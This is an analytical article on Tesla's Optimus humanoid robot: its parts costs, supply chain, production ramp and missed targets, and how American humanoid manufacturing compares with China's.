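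Musk told investors in July that Tesla "simply won't have enough AI chips" for Optimus unless it builds Terafab, a huge chip factory planned for Texas. The warning makes more sense for tens of millions of robots than for the first million. Phoenix Tech reported that Tesla hopes to start volume production at Terafab by the end of 2028.

Force and touch sensors get less attention but could cause more delay. A six-axis force sensor, fitted at a wrist for example, measures pushes and twists in every direction. To calibrate one after assembly, somebody has to load it with known weights in each direction and record how it responds. McKinsey found that only a few suppliers make such sensors, with little automation, and that fingertip touch sensors come mostly from start-ups with incompatible designs. If each robot had four force sensors and each sensor took 20 minutes to calibrate, building a million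 robots a year would keep about 220 calibration stations busy for 6,000 hours each. A company could manage that if it ordered the stations early enough.

### Why Tesla makes its own parts

Nobody sells a finished humanoid joint that would suit Optimus, the way suppliers sell engines to carmakers and processors to computer makers. This is partly because a supplier won't build a large factory until it has large orders, and a robot maker can't promise large orders until its robots work and parts are cheap. CSET's *Physical AI* adds that robot parts have slim profit margins and that every robot company wants different ones, which discourages suppliers further.

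Tesla can break the deadlock because the same company decides how many robots to build and how many parts to make. Its engineers can design a motor, its gears and its electronics to fit together, change all three in the same week, and keep the design secret. Tesla also avoids paying a supplier's profit. Tesla itself makes nearly all of the production equipment for Optimus, according to Phoenix Tech. Musk gave much of the credit for these "machines that make the machine" to an automation team in Germany, and said Tesla might buy more automation companies, Cailian Press reported.

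Because Tesla does so much itself, it has to pay for all the factories, however few robots it sells. Suppose the plants for its custom parts cost $5 billion and last five years. They would add $1,000 to the cost of each robot if Tesla made a million a year, but $50,000 if it made 20,000. A supplier that served ten robot companies could keep its machines busy even if one of those companies failed. For this reason, McKinsey expects robot makers to buy more of their parts from specialists by 2035, beginning with batteries, structural parts and computers. It expects them to keep making the most demanding actuators themselves for longer.

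New parts also explain the slow start that Musk expects. Tesla's cars had new motors and batteries, but their wheels, mirrors and windscreens came from suppliers that had made them for decades. Suppose each new part has a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. A product with five new parts then has a 59 per cent chance of starting on time. With 20 new parts, the chance is 12 per cent, and with 50 it is 0.5 per cent.

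The S-curve that Musk keeps mentioning can be written as

output at time t = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the factory's full output, r is the early growth rate and m is the moment when output reaches half of K. Early on, output doubles about every 0.69/r. Going from 1 per cent of full output to 50 per cent takes about 6.6 of the early doubling times, and going from 50 to 99 per cent takes as long again.

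A line with a full output of 20,000 robots a week makes 200 a week at 1 per cent of that output. If output doubled every two months at first, the line would go from there to 10,000 a week in about 13 months and 19,800 in a little over two years. If it doubled every four months, each stage would take twice as long. Output on a real line rises in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. It might stay at 500 a week for months because of one bad gear, then triple when somebody fixes the problem. In October 2026 Musk said that 20,000 a week was still at least a year away, according to Huxiu.

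He also told shareholders in December that volume production is 10 to 100 times as hard as designing the prototype, according to Ke Leixi. Robots could take over some of that work, but extra hands speed it up less than they do some other kinds of work. An Optimus can load a grinder or carry trays of gears to a furnace, but it can't make the grinder turn faster, shorten the time in the furnace, or work out why one batch of steel cracks. People will therefore have to get the first million-robot supply chain running, with robots as helpers, before the "recursive loop" that Musk expects to close quickly can contribute much.

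### What the parts cost

Estimates of what it costs to build a humanoid differ more than tenfold, mostly because they cover different robots and suppliers.

| Robot | Date | What the figure counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus, second generation, with Chinese suppliers | 2025 | Parts | $46,000 |
| The same robot without Chinese suppliers | 2025 | Parts | $131,000 |
| Humanoid with mostly Chinese parts | 2025 | Parts | $35,000 |
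| Typical range for humanoids | April 2026 | Parts | $30,000 to $150,000 |
| Unitree G1 | June 2026 | All production costs | $9,000 |
| Optimus, a year after reaching a million a year | November 2025 | Labour and materials, Musk's forecast | $20,000 to $30,000 |

The first two figures apparently come from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. RoboHorizon took them from a McKinsey report, but *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) quotes almost the same pair and names the bank, whose analysts priced the robot part by part. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) gives another version of the estimate, in which the legs cost about $21,000 and the hands about $9,500, out of a total of about $55,000. Tesla's newer hands have several times as many motors, so they probably make up more of the cost now.

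The $35,000 estimate is Bank of America's, as reported by the personal website Peregrinations. The wide range is McKinsey's, and Goldman Sachs published the same range in early 2024. Either costs hardly changed in two years, or the later estimate is based on the earlier one.

The Unitree figure is inferred from the G1's price, which Knuhtsen and colleagues put at $27,300 before tax, and its gross margin, which they put at 67 per cent. That leaves about $9,000 for making it. The G1 is about as tall as a seven-year-old and does not come with hands like those of Optimus, but it shows how cheap motors, gears and frames can become once a company makes thousands of robots with suppliers nearby.

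The most important number for an American factory is the gap between $46,000 and $131,000. Two comparisons suggest that this estimate is roughly accurate. SemiAnalysis calculated in *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* (March 2025) that an identical robot arm would cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Agility, which builds small numbers of its Digit robots in Oregon, spends about $150,000 on parts for each one.

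The gap is $85,000 a robot. If it stayed that large, avoiding Chinese suppliers would cost Tesla an extra $85 billion a year at a million robots, about three-quarters of its current annual revenue. The gap would surely shrink, because much of it comes from the high price of parts that Western workshops make in small batches. American robot makers are already trying to close it. 1X has lowered its costs by making many of its parts in the United States, and Figure makes its own actuators, hands and batteries, according to Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*. But SemiAnalysis cautions that parts with an American label often depend on Chinese components and materials further up the supply chain.

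### Can Tesla reach $20,000?

Musk's cost target has risen. In 2022 he guessed that Optimus would sell for less than $20,000. In 2025 Tesla was still aiming for a production cost of $20,000. Analysts told Luna Sun of the South China Morning Post that this might be impossible without Chinese suppliers. By November 2025 Musk expected labour and materials alone to cost $20,000 to $30,000 per robot about a year after output reached a million a year, which he called "a pretty safe estimate".

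According to Phoenix Tech, Musk said in December 2026 that the cost of manufacturing Optimus was getting close to what Tesla expects the Cybercab to cost. He did not give a figure. Tesla had opened orders for the Cybercab at $29,990 the month before, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). If Tesla means to make a profit on the car, it expects to build it for less than that, and Optimus still costs somewhat more than the car's expected cost.

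The target looks demanding given how many actuators a humanoid needs. Actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If Tesla spent half the cost of a $25,000 robot on them, it would have $12,500 for the 28 in the body and the 50 to 100 in the hands, or roughly $100 to $160 for each motor with its gears, sensors and electronics. A harmonic reducer alone cost $234 on average in 2024, so 14 of them would use up about $3,300 of that budget.

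Volume should help a great deal. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a fairly constant percentage every time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern that economists call Wright's law. If the first N₀ robots brought the cost to C₀, and each doubling cuts it by a share λ, then

cost after N robots = C₀ × (N/N₀)^(log₂(1 − λ))

Suppose Tesla has built 10,000 robots and wants each one to cost $25,000, the middle of Musk's range. The table gives the total number it would have to build.

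| Cost of parts after 10,000 robots | 15% cheaper with each doubling | 20% cheaper with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $46,000 (Chinese suppliers) | 135,000 | 66,000 |
| $131,000 (no Chinese suppliers) | 11.7 million | 1.7 million |

Starting from Chinese prices, Tesla would reach Musk's range long before it made a million robots a year. Without Chinese suppliers, it could reach that range on his schedule only if costs fell unusually fast. Both rows slightly understate Tesla's costs because they leave out assembly labour, which Musk's range includes. They may also overstate how fast costs would fall. Tesla's custom gears could become much cheaper, but motors, bearings and batteries come from industries whose output has already doubled many times.

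Morgan Stanley was far more cautious in May 2025. It expected a humanoid in a rich country to cost about $150,000 in 2028 and still $50,000 in 2050, or as little as $15,000 in countries that use cheaper Chinese parts. That forecast looks too slow, because Unitree already sells a small but complete robot for $27,300. The bank and Musk both expect prices to fall, and disagree mostly about how soon Western factories can match Chinese prices.

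Having Optimus build Optimus, Musk's other reason to expect lower costs, won't reduce the cost of parts while the robots only do assembly. Once the robots are good enough, Tesla can use them in the plants where it makes its own parts, but it can't put them in its suppliers' plants in China. The more of Optimus's parts Tesla buys there, the less its robots can do to make Optimus cheaper.

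## How far has Tesla got with making Optimus?

Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August 2026, up from a few dozen in the spring, according to Lambert. Tesla has published no production figures. If "several hundred" means 400, output was about 2 per cent of the 20,000 a week that the Fremont line is designed to make. Tesla had reported no revenue from the robot by December.

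### Targets and results

Musk introduced the robot in August 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume, and said Tesla would probably have a prototype the following year. Tesla met that target. The table compares it and later targets with their results.

| Date of target | Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Walked on stage in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production in 2023 | Began in 2026 |
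| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla by the end of 2025 | None yet |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful things by the end of 2025 | None doing useful work in January 2026 |
| March 2025 | 50,000 robots made in 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
| October 2025 | Version 3 unveiled in February or March 2026 | Apparently not yet unveiled |
| October 2025 | A line for a million a year by the end of 2026 | Mostly installed by October |
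| January 2026 | Model S and X production over by the end of June | Ended in early May |
| January 2026 | The Optimus line running before the end of 2026 | Early production by October |
| October 2026 | Deliveries outside Tesla around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week in a year, "maybe longer" | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | A useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

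Tesla's internal plan for 2025 was to make 10,000 robots. In January 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would probably fall short but would still make several thousand, and by March he was hoping for about 5,000. Tesla never published a total. TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* judged it unlikely that Tesla had reached 5,000. By August 2026, the forecast of 50,000 for that year was also out of reach, because even making 1,000 a week through December would have added only about 22,000.

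Musk promised in October 2025 that version 3 would look "so real that you'll need to poke it", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In April 2026 he told investors that it was almost ready to demonstrate, according to a transcript from Equibles, but the demonstration slipped to later in the year. Tesla started making the robot without demonstrating it first. Modern Robotics & A.I. mentioned no unveiling in its account of the shareholders' meeting on 3 December. In October Musk had also promised a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed, which was due by about 21 December.

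Tesla met or nearly met four of the nine targets in the table whose outcome is clear. It usually missed the others by a year or more, and it beat none of the nine by more than a few months. The count looks close to Musk's rule that his dates have an even chance of being met, but under that rule Tesla should also finish early about as often as late.

Apart from the prototype, the targets Tesla met depended on clearing a factory floor and installing machines, which a company with enough money and experience can schedule fairly well. It missed the targets that required a finished design or a robot that could do useful work.

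### Fremont and Texas

Tesla made the Model S and Model X, its oldest and most expensive cars, at Fremont, on lines that could build about 100,000 a year. By early 2026 it was selling far fewer. It stopped making them in early May, removed the lines and began installing equipment for Optimus. Electrek called the plan to convert the space in about four months "genuinely ambitious", and noted that Musk had declined to predict how many robots Tesla would make. Tesla announced the first robots made to its mass-production standard on 21 October, about five and a half months after the last car.

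Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first-generation line at Fremont, designed to make a million robots a year, and a second-generation line at Giga Texas, near Austin, with a planned "long-term" capacity of ten million a year. That is about one robot every three seconds, and more than five times the number of cars Tesla makes.

According to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Tesla's Fremont factory makes version 3 of Optimus and its Austin factory will make version 4, for which Tesla plans to produce even more of the parts itself, including some circuit boards. This matches the plan Musk gave Patel in February. By July, the Austin building was going up quickly. In Equibles' transcript, Musk expects production there to start around the summer of 2027.

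That schedule leaves little time to learn from Fremont. If Tesla starts in Texas in the summer of 2027, it will be installing machines for version 4 before version 3 has reached full output or gone to a paying customer. Tesla may be able to change the machines later, but if the hand had a serious fault that appeared only after a year of use, much of the second factory would already be in place by the time Tesla found it.

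Tesla may also never sell Version 3 in its present form. Lambert, citing The Information, wrote that the robots now leaving the line are not the version Tesla plans to sell, which still has to pass stricter durability tests. Tesla was more optimistic in October. According to Huxiu, it told investors that its processes were already good enough to make a commercial product, although the hardware and the way of building it would keep changing.

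### Capacity and output

The figure of a million robots a year is a designed capacity, meaning what the finished line should produce if every machine runs at its intended speed and is never short of parts. People often quote it as if Tesla were about to make that many. Installed capacity is what the machines already in the building could produce under the same conditions, and output is the number of robots that actually leave the line.

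A simple formula connects them. If a line has an installed capacity of C, runs for a share a of the planned time, works at a share s of its intended speed, and a share q of its robots pass inspection, then

output = C × a × s × q

A production line designed to make a million robots a year would make 280,000 if it ran 70 per cent of the time, at half speed, and 80 per cent of its robots passed inspection. None of those figures would be surprising in a new factory. A shortage of any part would reduce output further.

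Tesla makes the same distinction in its quarterly reports, where a note under a table of factories reads "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate". Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists a capacity of more than 2.1 million Model 3 and Model Y cars a year across four factories. In the third quarter it built 457,387 of them, according to Tesla (2026), an annual rate of 1.83 million, or about 86 per cent of that capacity.

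Tesla lists capacity to build more than 125,000 of its steel pickup, the Cybertruck, each year. In the third quarter, it built only 7,004 vehicles in the category that includes the Cybertruck. Even if all of them had been Cybertrucks, the line would have run at 22 per cent of capacity, so Tesla can build several times more of the trucks than people buy.

Tesla has not yet given an installed capacity for Optimus. It listed both robot factories as "construction" in April and July. In October it changed Fremont to "early ramp" but left the capacity blank, and it disclosed no output, orders or sales. The blank is a little surprising, because in July Tesla gave figures for three battery and materials plants at the same stage, noting that such figures include capacity it expects to have. It could have entered a million for Fremont on that basis. Tesla may not know what the present machines will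 be able to make, because parts of the robot are still changing.

### The dates Tesla now gives

Musk told investors on 21 October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the Fremont line and would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach a rate of a million robots a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla would therefore reach that rate, about 20,000 robots a week, in late October 2027 at the earliest. Musk expected to solve the remaining problems with the hand, the AI and the robot's durability around the end of 2027, and begin deliveries to other companies then. The first customers would use it for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. He warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

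At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected a very useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. He also said Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. He gave no number for "at scale", as Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*. The window was the same one he had given six weeks earlier, in October, but that is weak evidence that Tesla will meet a deadline more than a year away.

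The October and December statements are consistent only if Tesla keeps most of the robots it makes in 2027. It could use some of them in the Optimus Academy, which needs 10,000 to 20,000. Making that many would take 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week, the rate that Tesla's managers hoped to exceed by the end of 2026, but at most a week at 20,000 a week. At that rate, even making a robot for each of Tesla's roughly 130,000 employees would take less than seven weeks.

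Tesla would therefore have little reason to run Fremont at full speed until the robots could do enough work for somebody to pay for them, so the production date depends on the hand and the software, however well the factory performs.

A first delivery would be weaker evidence of progress than it sounds. Tesla delivered its first 30 Model 3s in July 2017, all to employees, and then spent most of a year learning to build the car in quantity. Tesla could meet the end-of-2027 target for Optimus by lending a few dozen robots to one friendly company, with Tesla engineers on site.

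### How long earlier products took

Tesla has taken several hard-to-make products from a first unit to volume production. The table shows how long each took to reach an early milestone, which in most cases was well below the line's capacity.

| Product | Start | Milestone | Months | Tesla's earlier target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | First cars, July 2017 | 5,000 in a week, June 2018 | 12 | 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 |
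| Cybertruck | First truck, July 2023 | 1,000 in a week, April 2024 | 9 | Production from late 2021 |
| 4680 battery cells | Pilot line shown, September 2020 | Cells for 1,000 cars in a week, December 2022 | 27 | 100 GWh a year by 2022 |
| Semi, an electric lorry | First deliveries, December 2022 | Start of a full-scale factory, due in 2026 | About 48 | Production in 2019 |
| Optimus version 3 | Small batches, spring 2026 | 20,000 in a week, October 2027 at the earliest | At least 17 | 50,000 robots in 2026 |

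How Optimus's production ramp compares with those of Tesla's vehicles depends a good deal on what counts as volume. In Electrek's view, for instance, the Cybertruck took more than a year to reach a meaningful volume. By the modest standard of 1,000 a week, Optimus is doing about as well as Tesla's vehicles did. If Tesla reaches that rate by early 2027, it will have taken about nine months from the first small batches.

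The Model 3 is the most encouraging case, despite its delays. In July 2017 Musk expected Tesla to make 20,000 of the cars that December, but it made 2,425 in the whole quarter. Tesla reached 5,000 a week in the last week of June 2018, six months late, after adding an assembly line in a tent beside the factory. Over the next three months it averaged about 4,100 a week. A record week for Optimus would therefore be poor evidence of how many robots Tesla can make consistently.

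The 4680 cell resembles Optimus more closely. It is a large cylindrical battery that Tesla designed to be cheaper than the ones it was buying. Part of the saving was supposed to come from coating the electrodes with dry powder instead of a wet paste that has to pass through long ovens. Nobody sold machines that could do this at the speed Tesla wanted, so it had to develop the process while building the factory. In the meantime, it put cells with one conventional electrode into cars. It announced dry coating for both electrodes only in early 2026, more than five years after it first showed the cell. By mid-2026 its installed capacity in Texas was a little over 40 gigawatt-hours a year, which is large for a factory but well under half of what Musk had forecast for 2022.

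Tesla's custom gears and artificial hands are closer in difficulty to the dry electrode than to the Model 3's doors and seats. According to AllMind, Musk told investors in July that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any product Tesla had made before.

A new factory can start production much faster if it makes a familiar product. Tesla began building its Shanghai plant in January 2019, delivered the first cars by the end of December and could soon make 3,000 a week. But Tesla was already making the same car in California and had found its faults there. The second Optimus factory would have that advantage only if it made the same robot as the first.

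The most recent comparison is the Cybercab, which Tesla began producing in the second quarter of 2026, as it had planned in October 2025. By July it listed a capacity of more than 125,000 a year, or about 2,400 a week. In December it said more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas. If those were most of the Cybercabs it had built, Tesla had averaged only about 40 or 50 a week since production began. It was already making Optimus faster than that in August, although a robot is much smaller than a car.

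### Do the dates slip for ever?

Musk's critics can point to a long list of missed deadlines. In November 2017 Tesla unveiled the Semi, a lorry it promised for 2019, and a new Roadster sports car it promised for 2020. In July 2026 Tesla was still commissioning the Semi's main factory and listed the Roadster's status as "design development". In April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla did not offer rides without a safety monitor in the car until January 2026.

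The date for selling Optimus has moved in the same way. In April 2024, Musk thought outside sales might begin by the end of 2025, 20 months away. In October 2026, he expected the first deliveries around the end of 2027, about 14 months away. The goal had come only six months closer in 30 months, or one month for every five that passed. At that rate, the remaining 14 months would take 70, and customers would get their first robots in the summer of 2032. This estimate rests on only two data points and is probably too pessimistic, since Tesla now has most of a production line, which it did not have in 2024.

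There is also good evidence on Musk's side. In 2014 Tesla planned to make 500,000 cars a year by 2020. Two years later, after a surge of orders for the Model 3, Musk brought the target forward to 2018. Tesla made about 255,000 cars in 2018 and about 510,000 in 2020, so it reached the target two years later than Musk's revised date but met the original one, which many people in the car industry had thought absurd. Tesla's storage business has grown even faster. It installed 3 gigawatt-hours of large and household batteries in 2020 and 46.7 in 2025.

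Tesla's successful cars and batteries were products that people already knew how to use. A driver could drive a Model 3 home, and a power company could connect a battery to the grid. Tesla's worst delays were in driverless cars, and they came from software that had to operate in the world without human help. Optimus needs the same kind of software as well as a difficult new factory, so its prospects look better when judged by Tesla's record on cars and batteries than by the company's record on driverless cars.

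### What a million a year by late 2027 would require

If Tesla reaches 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026, as its managers hope, it will have to double output 4.3 times to reach 20,000. Output of Tesla's Model 3 doubled about every two and a quarter months as it rose from 793 cars in the last seven working days of 2017 to 5,031 in the last week of June 2018. At the same pace, Optimus output would reach 20,000 a week in just under ten months, in late October 2027.

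That is almost exactly Musk's earliest date, which suggests he is not making the number up. But it leaves no room for delays. Optimus would have to match the Model 3's fastest growth and sustain it for 4.3 doublings, whereas the car managed 2.7 before levelling off. If production instead follows the S-curve Musk expects, with the same early pace, Fremont would be making 10,000 robots a week in October 2027 and reach 19,000 in about August 2028.

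If output doubled every four and a half months instead, half the Model 3's pace, the line would reach 10,000 a week around the start of August 2028 and 19,000 in early 2030. That is close to Musk's forecast in April 2025, when he told investors he felt confident of making a million Optimus robots a year by 2030, and possibly in 2029. Tesla could fall two years behind its present schedule and still meet that earlier forecast.

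## Can America compete with China in making humanoids?

Musk presents Optimus as America's best hope of keeping up with Chinese industry. "We definitely can't win with just humans," he told Patel and Collison. He argued that China has four times as many people and that they work harder. Americans who staff a refinery cannot also build cars, so without robots the country can do only about a quarter as much. Patel asked whether China would dominate unless robots started building robots within a few years. "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate," Musk replied, according to Cheeky Pint's transcript.

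### Musk's figures

Musk supported the argument with three comparisons.

| Musk's claim | Official figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China has about four times as many people | 1.405 billion and 342 million in 2025 | 4.1 times |
| China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined | About 70% of refining, averaged over 20 strategic minerals | 2.3 times |
| China will make over three times as much electricity in 2026 | About 10.4 and 4.4 trillion kWh in 2025 | 2.4 times |

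The claim about people is right. The claim about refining is roughly right for the minerals the International Energy Agency tracks, such as lithium, cobalt and rare earths. It is too high for the most common metals, since China makes a little over half of the world's steel and refines a little under half of its copper.

Musk's electricity claim is wrong. To generate three times as much electricity as America, China would have had to raise its output by more than a quarter in 2026, but its demand grew by only about 5 per cent in 2025. Musk may have been thinking of capacity. At full power, China's power stations could produce about three times as much as America's, but many are solar and wind farms, which rarely run at full power.

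Musk also thought China might have higher productivity per person, but an American factory worker produces at least four times as much by value as a Chinese one, mostly because of better equipment and more expensive products. China has more than 100 million manufacturing workers and America has fewer than 13 million, yet China's factories add less than twice as much value as America's. Chinese employees do work longer, about 49 hours a week according to official figures, compared with about 40 in American factories.

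Population is a poor guide to manufacturing strength. South Korea has about a seventh as many people as the United States and builds far more ships. China's population advantage isn't growing either. Deaths there exceeded births by more than three million in 2025, while America still had more births than deaths. China's population is also ageing, so it has as much reason as America to want robots.

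### Why the loop might favour China

Patel objected that if skilled factory labour determines who can build the most humanoids, China will build more of them, and those robots will help it build still more. "Well, we'll see. Maybe," Musk replied, then said that America could quickly get a small number of robots to build more robots.

China's lead goes beyond its workforce. It makes about three times as many motor vehicles as the United States, so it has more factories that can produce motors, batteries and castings. In 2024 China installed about 295,000 industrial robots and the United States about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Wright's law also helps whichever company has built the most robots. If the cost per robot falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, a company that has built eight times as many as its rival can build the next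 one for about half the cost.

How good would American robots have to be to make up for a smaller workforce? In the earlier model, people limit production to H/((1 − c)L) robots a year, where H is the hours they can supply, L the labour in one robot and c the share of it that robots do. If China has k times as many human hours and L is the same in both countries, America can match China's output only if

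1 − c(America) = (1 − c(China))/k

The table uses k = 4 for the difference in population and k = 8 for the difference in factory workers.

| Share of the work robots do in China | Share needed in America, k = 4 | Share needed in America, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 98.8% |

Musk's guess of 10 to 20 per cent for version 3 would not be nearly enough even if Chinese factories used no humanoids. Higher American productivity would narrow the gap, but that advantage comes partly from industries that have little in common with robot making.

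### How a late starter could overtake

Musk's reply makes more sense if America is the first to build robots that can do all the work. Human labour would then stop limiting production, and the number of American robots would double every T years. If China took τ years longer to reach the same point, America would by then have multiplied its robots by

2^(τ/T)

America would need a lead of two doubling times to cancel a fourfold disadvantage. That is six months if the number of robots doubles every three months, as in the earlier model that counted only labour. It is two years if the number doubles every year, which is closer to Binder's result for a fully automated economy, and six years if it doubles every three years.

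So the disagreement between Musk and Patel is largely about how fast the loop would run. If it ran very fast, a small American lead in software could outweigh China's factories, but if it ran slowly, China would have time to copy the software while its factories kept it ahead. Once both countries had equally good robots, China's larger industrial base would again help it, because its robots would have more machine tools, refineries and power stations to use.

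Musk's own dates suggest that America's advantage in chips would last only one to two years after Optimus becomes useful at scale, which he now expects around the end of 2027. He said that China would be making vast numbers of advanced chips if it could buy the equipment from the Dutch company ASML, and predicted that it would have "pretty compelling chips in three or four years", meaning 2029 or 2030. Even with the Optimus he expects in 2027, people would probably still do most of the work of building robots.

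An American loop would also need parts and machines from outside China. Allies could supply many of them, including harmonic reducers from Japan, roller screws from Sweden and machine tools from Germany. Musk compared China with America alone, but the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea together have about 970 million people, so China has only about 1.5 times as many. Cooperating with these countries would ease America's shortage of people more than the first million robots could.

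### Who makes humanoids now?

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. Five estimates range from 19,100 to more than 40,000.

| Source of the estimate | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World, over 97% Chinese |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World, 95% Chinese |
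| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 | Chinese makers, 97% of the world total |

Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own figure. The others come from TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

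The lower estimates look more reliable, because at least one of them roughly agrees with a company's accounts. UBTech reported selling 921 full-size humanoids in those six months, and Counterpoint's estimate of the company's market share implies about 970. But analysts can also undercount. In January, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported an estimate by the consultancy Omdia that Unitree had shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025. Unitree's prospectus later put the figure at 5,215.

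Sales have grown quickly since. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, about 45 per cent more than the average for the previous two quarters. The five largest sellers, all Chinese, had 85 per cent of the market, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The table shows the three leaders' shipments, estimated from their market shares, and lists the main American makers for comparison.

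| Maker | Country | Latest output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | About 4,600 in the third quarter | Not published |
| Unitree | China | About 4,200 in the third quarter | $4,900 to $29,900 |
| UBTech | China | About 3,200 in the third quarter | Not published |
| Tesla | United States | Several hundred a week in August | Not on sale |
| Figure | United States | Up to one an hour in April | Not published |
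| Agility | United States | About 75 in use | About $200,000 |
| 1X | United States | Not published | $20,000 |
| Apptronik | United States | Not published | Not published |
| Boston Dynamics | United States, Korean owner | Not published | Not published |

Shipment counts exaggerate China's lead in production because Tesla keeps its robots. If Tesla made 400 a week for a quarter, it would build 5,200, more than AgiBot shipped in the third quarter. Yet Counterpoint does not list Tesla among the five largest sellers, even though about 800 robots would have been enough for fifth place. The figures for 2025 also differ. Robotics & Automation News reported that Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5 per cent of installations, which is roughly 800 robots. Omdia estimated that Tesla and Figure had each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026).

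America could therefore overtake China in humanoid production even without robots that build robots, because Tesla has built a very large production line. Smart Analytics Global expects worldwide shipments of about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to GDN Online. Tesla's Fremont factory alone could make twice the 2030 figure if it ever reached its designed capacity. But China could respond by building its own factories, and it has more parts suppliers.

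Other American plans are smaller. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to have an American factory that can make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. In late 2025, 1X agreed to offer up to 10,000 of its Neo robots over five years to companies owned by EQT, a Swedish investment firm. China's AgiBot and Unitree together shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

### What a cheap Unitree can do

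Patel's figures of $6,000 and $13,000 roughly match the prices of two small Unitree robots, the R1 and the G1. The R1 is about 1.2 metres tall, weighs about 25 kilograms and lasts around an hour on a charge. The G1 is slightly taller, weighs 35 kilograms and lasts about two hours. Both can walk, run, dance and recover from a shove, and they often move better than much more expensive machines.

Their arms are far less capable. The cheapest versions have no working fingers. A G1's arm can lift only about two kilograms, while Agility's Digit can carry a 16-kilogram box. A G1 could wave to customers or carry a small parcel, but it could not load sheet metal at BMW. It would also need several battery changes in one shift.

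The advertised prices don't include everything a buyer may need. Customers cannot write their own control programs for the basic G1, so laboratories buy a more expensive version, and useful hands cost extra. Unitree's prospectus gives an average price of about 166,400 yuan (roughly $24,000) for its humanoids in 2025. That is much closer to the $27,300 that Knuhtsen and colleagues gave for the G1 than to its current starting price of $13,500.

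Musk had good reason to call these robots a different product from Optimus. Unitree's H2 is a better comparison because it is about 1.8 metres tall, the same height as Optimus. It sells for $29,900 before tax and shipping, which is about the most Musk hopes to spend on making each Optimus at high volume. However, the H2 lacks hands like the ones Tesla is developing.

Robots for factories cost much more, even in China. UBTech earned 590 million yuan from its 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, or about $95,000 each, although that includes some services. Useful Chinese robots may therefore cost about seven times Unitree's $13,500 and about half of Agility's $200,000.

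### Who buys the robots?

More than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 were used for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Counterpoint. About 19 per cent greeted and guided customers, 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehouses. Manufacturing and warehouses together took about 4,000 robots.

TechNode reported that more than 70 per cent went to industrial and commercial users. Both figures can be right if "commercial" includes companies that rent out dancing robots. Counterpoint describes such a rental market in China, where AgiBot's small X2 is popular. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

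Most of the third-quarter growth also came from outside factories, in parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). A robot that entertains visitors can earn money for its owner, but it does not help build other robots, so most of China's current sales do not contribute to the loop that worried Patel.

China nevertheless seems to have more humanoids in factories than America does. AgiBot says that more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese plants, though it has not shown how much they produce. UBTech itself estimated that its robots were at most half as productive as a person. Even the robots sold for research could help China compete, because they give its engineers experience in making and repairing thousands of machines, and the robots in training centres produce the kind of data Tesla wants from its Academy.

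### Warnings of a bubble

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned in November 2025 that the humanoid industry might be growing too fast. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She said very similar robots could flood the market and leave less room for research. By late 2026 China had more than 200 makers, according to an El País report cited by Modern Robotics & A.I.

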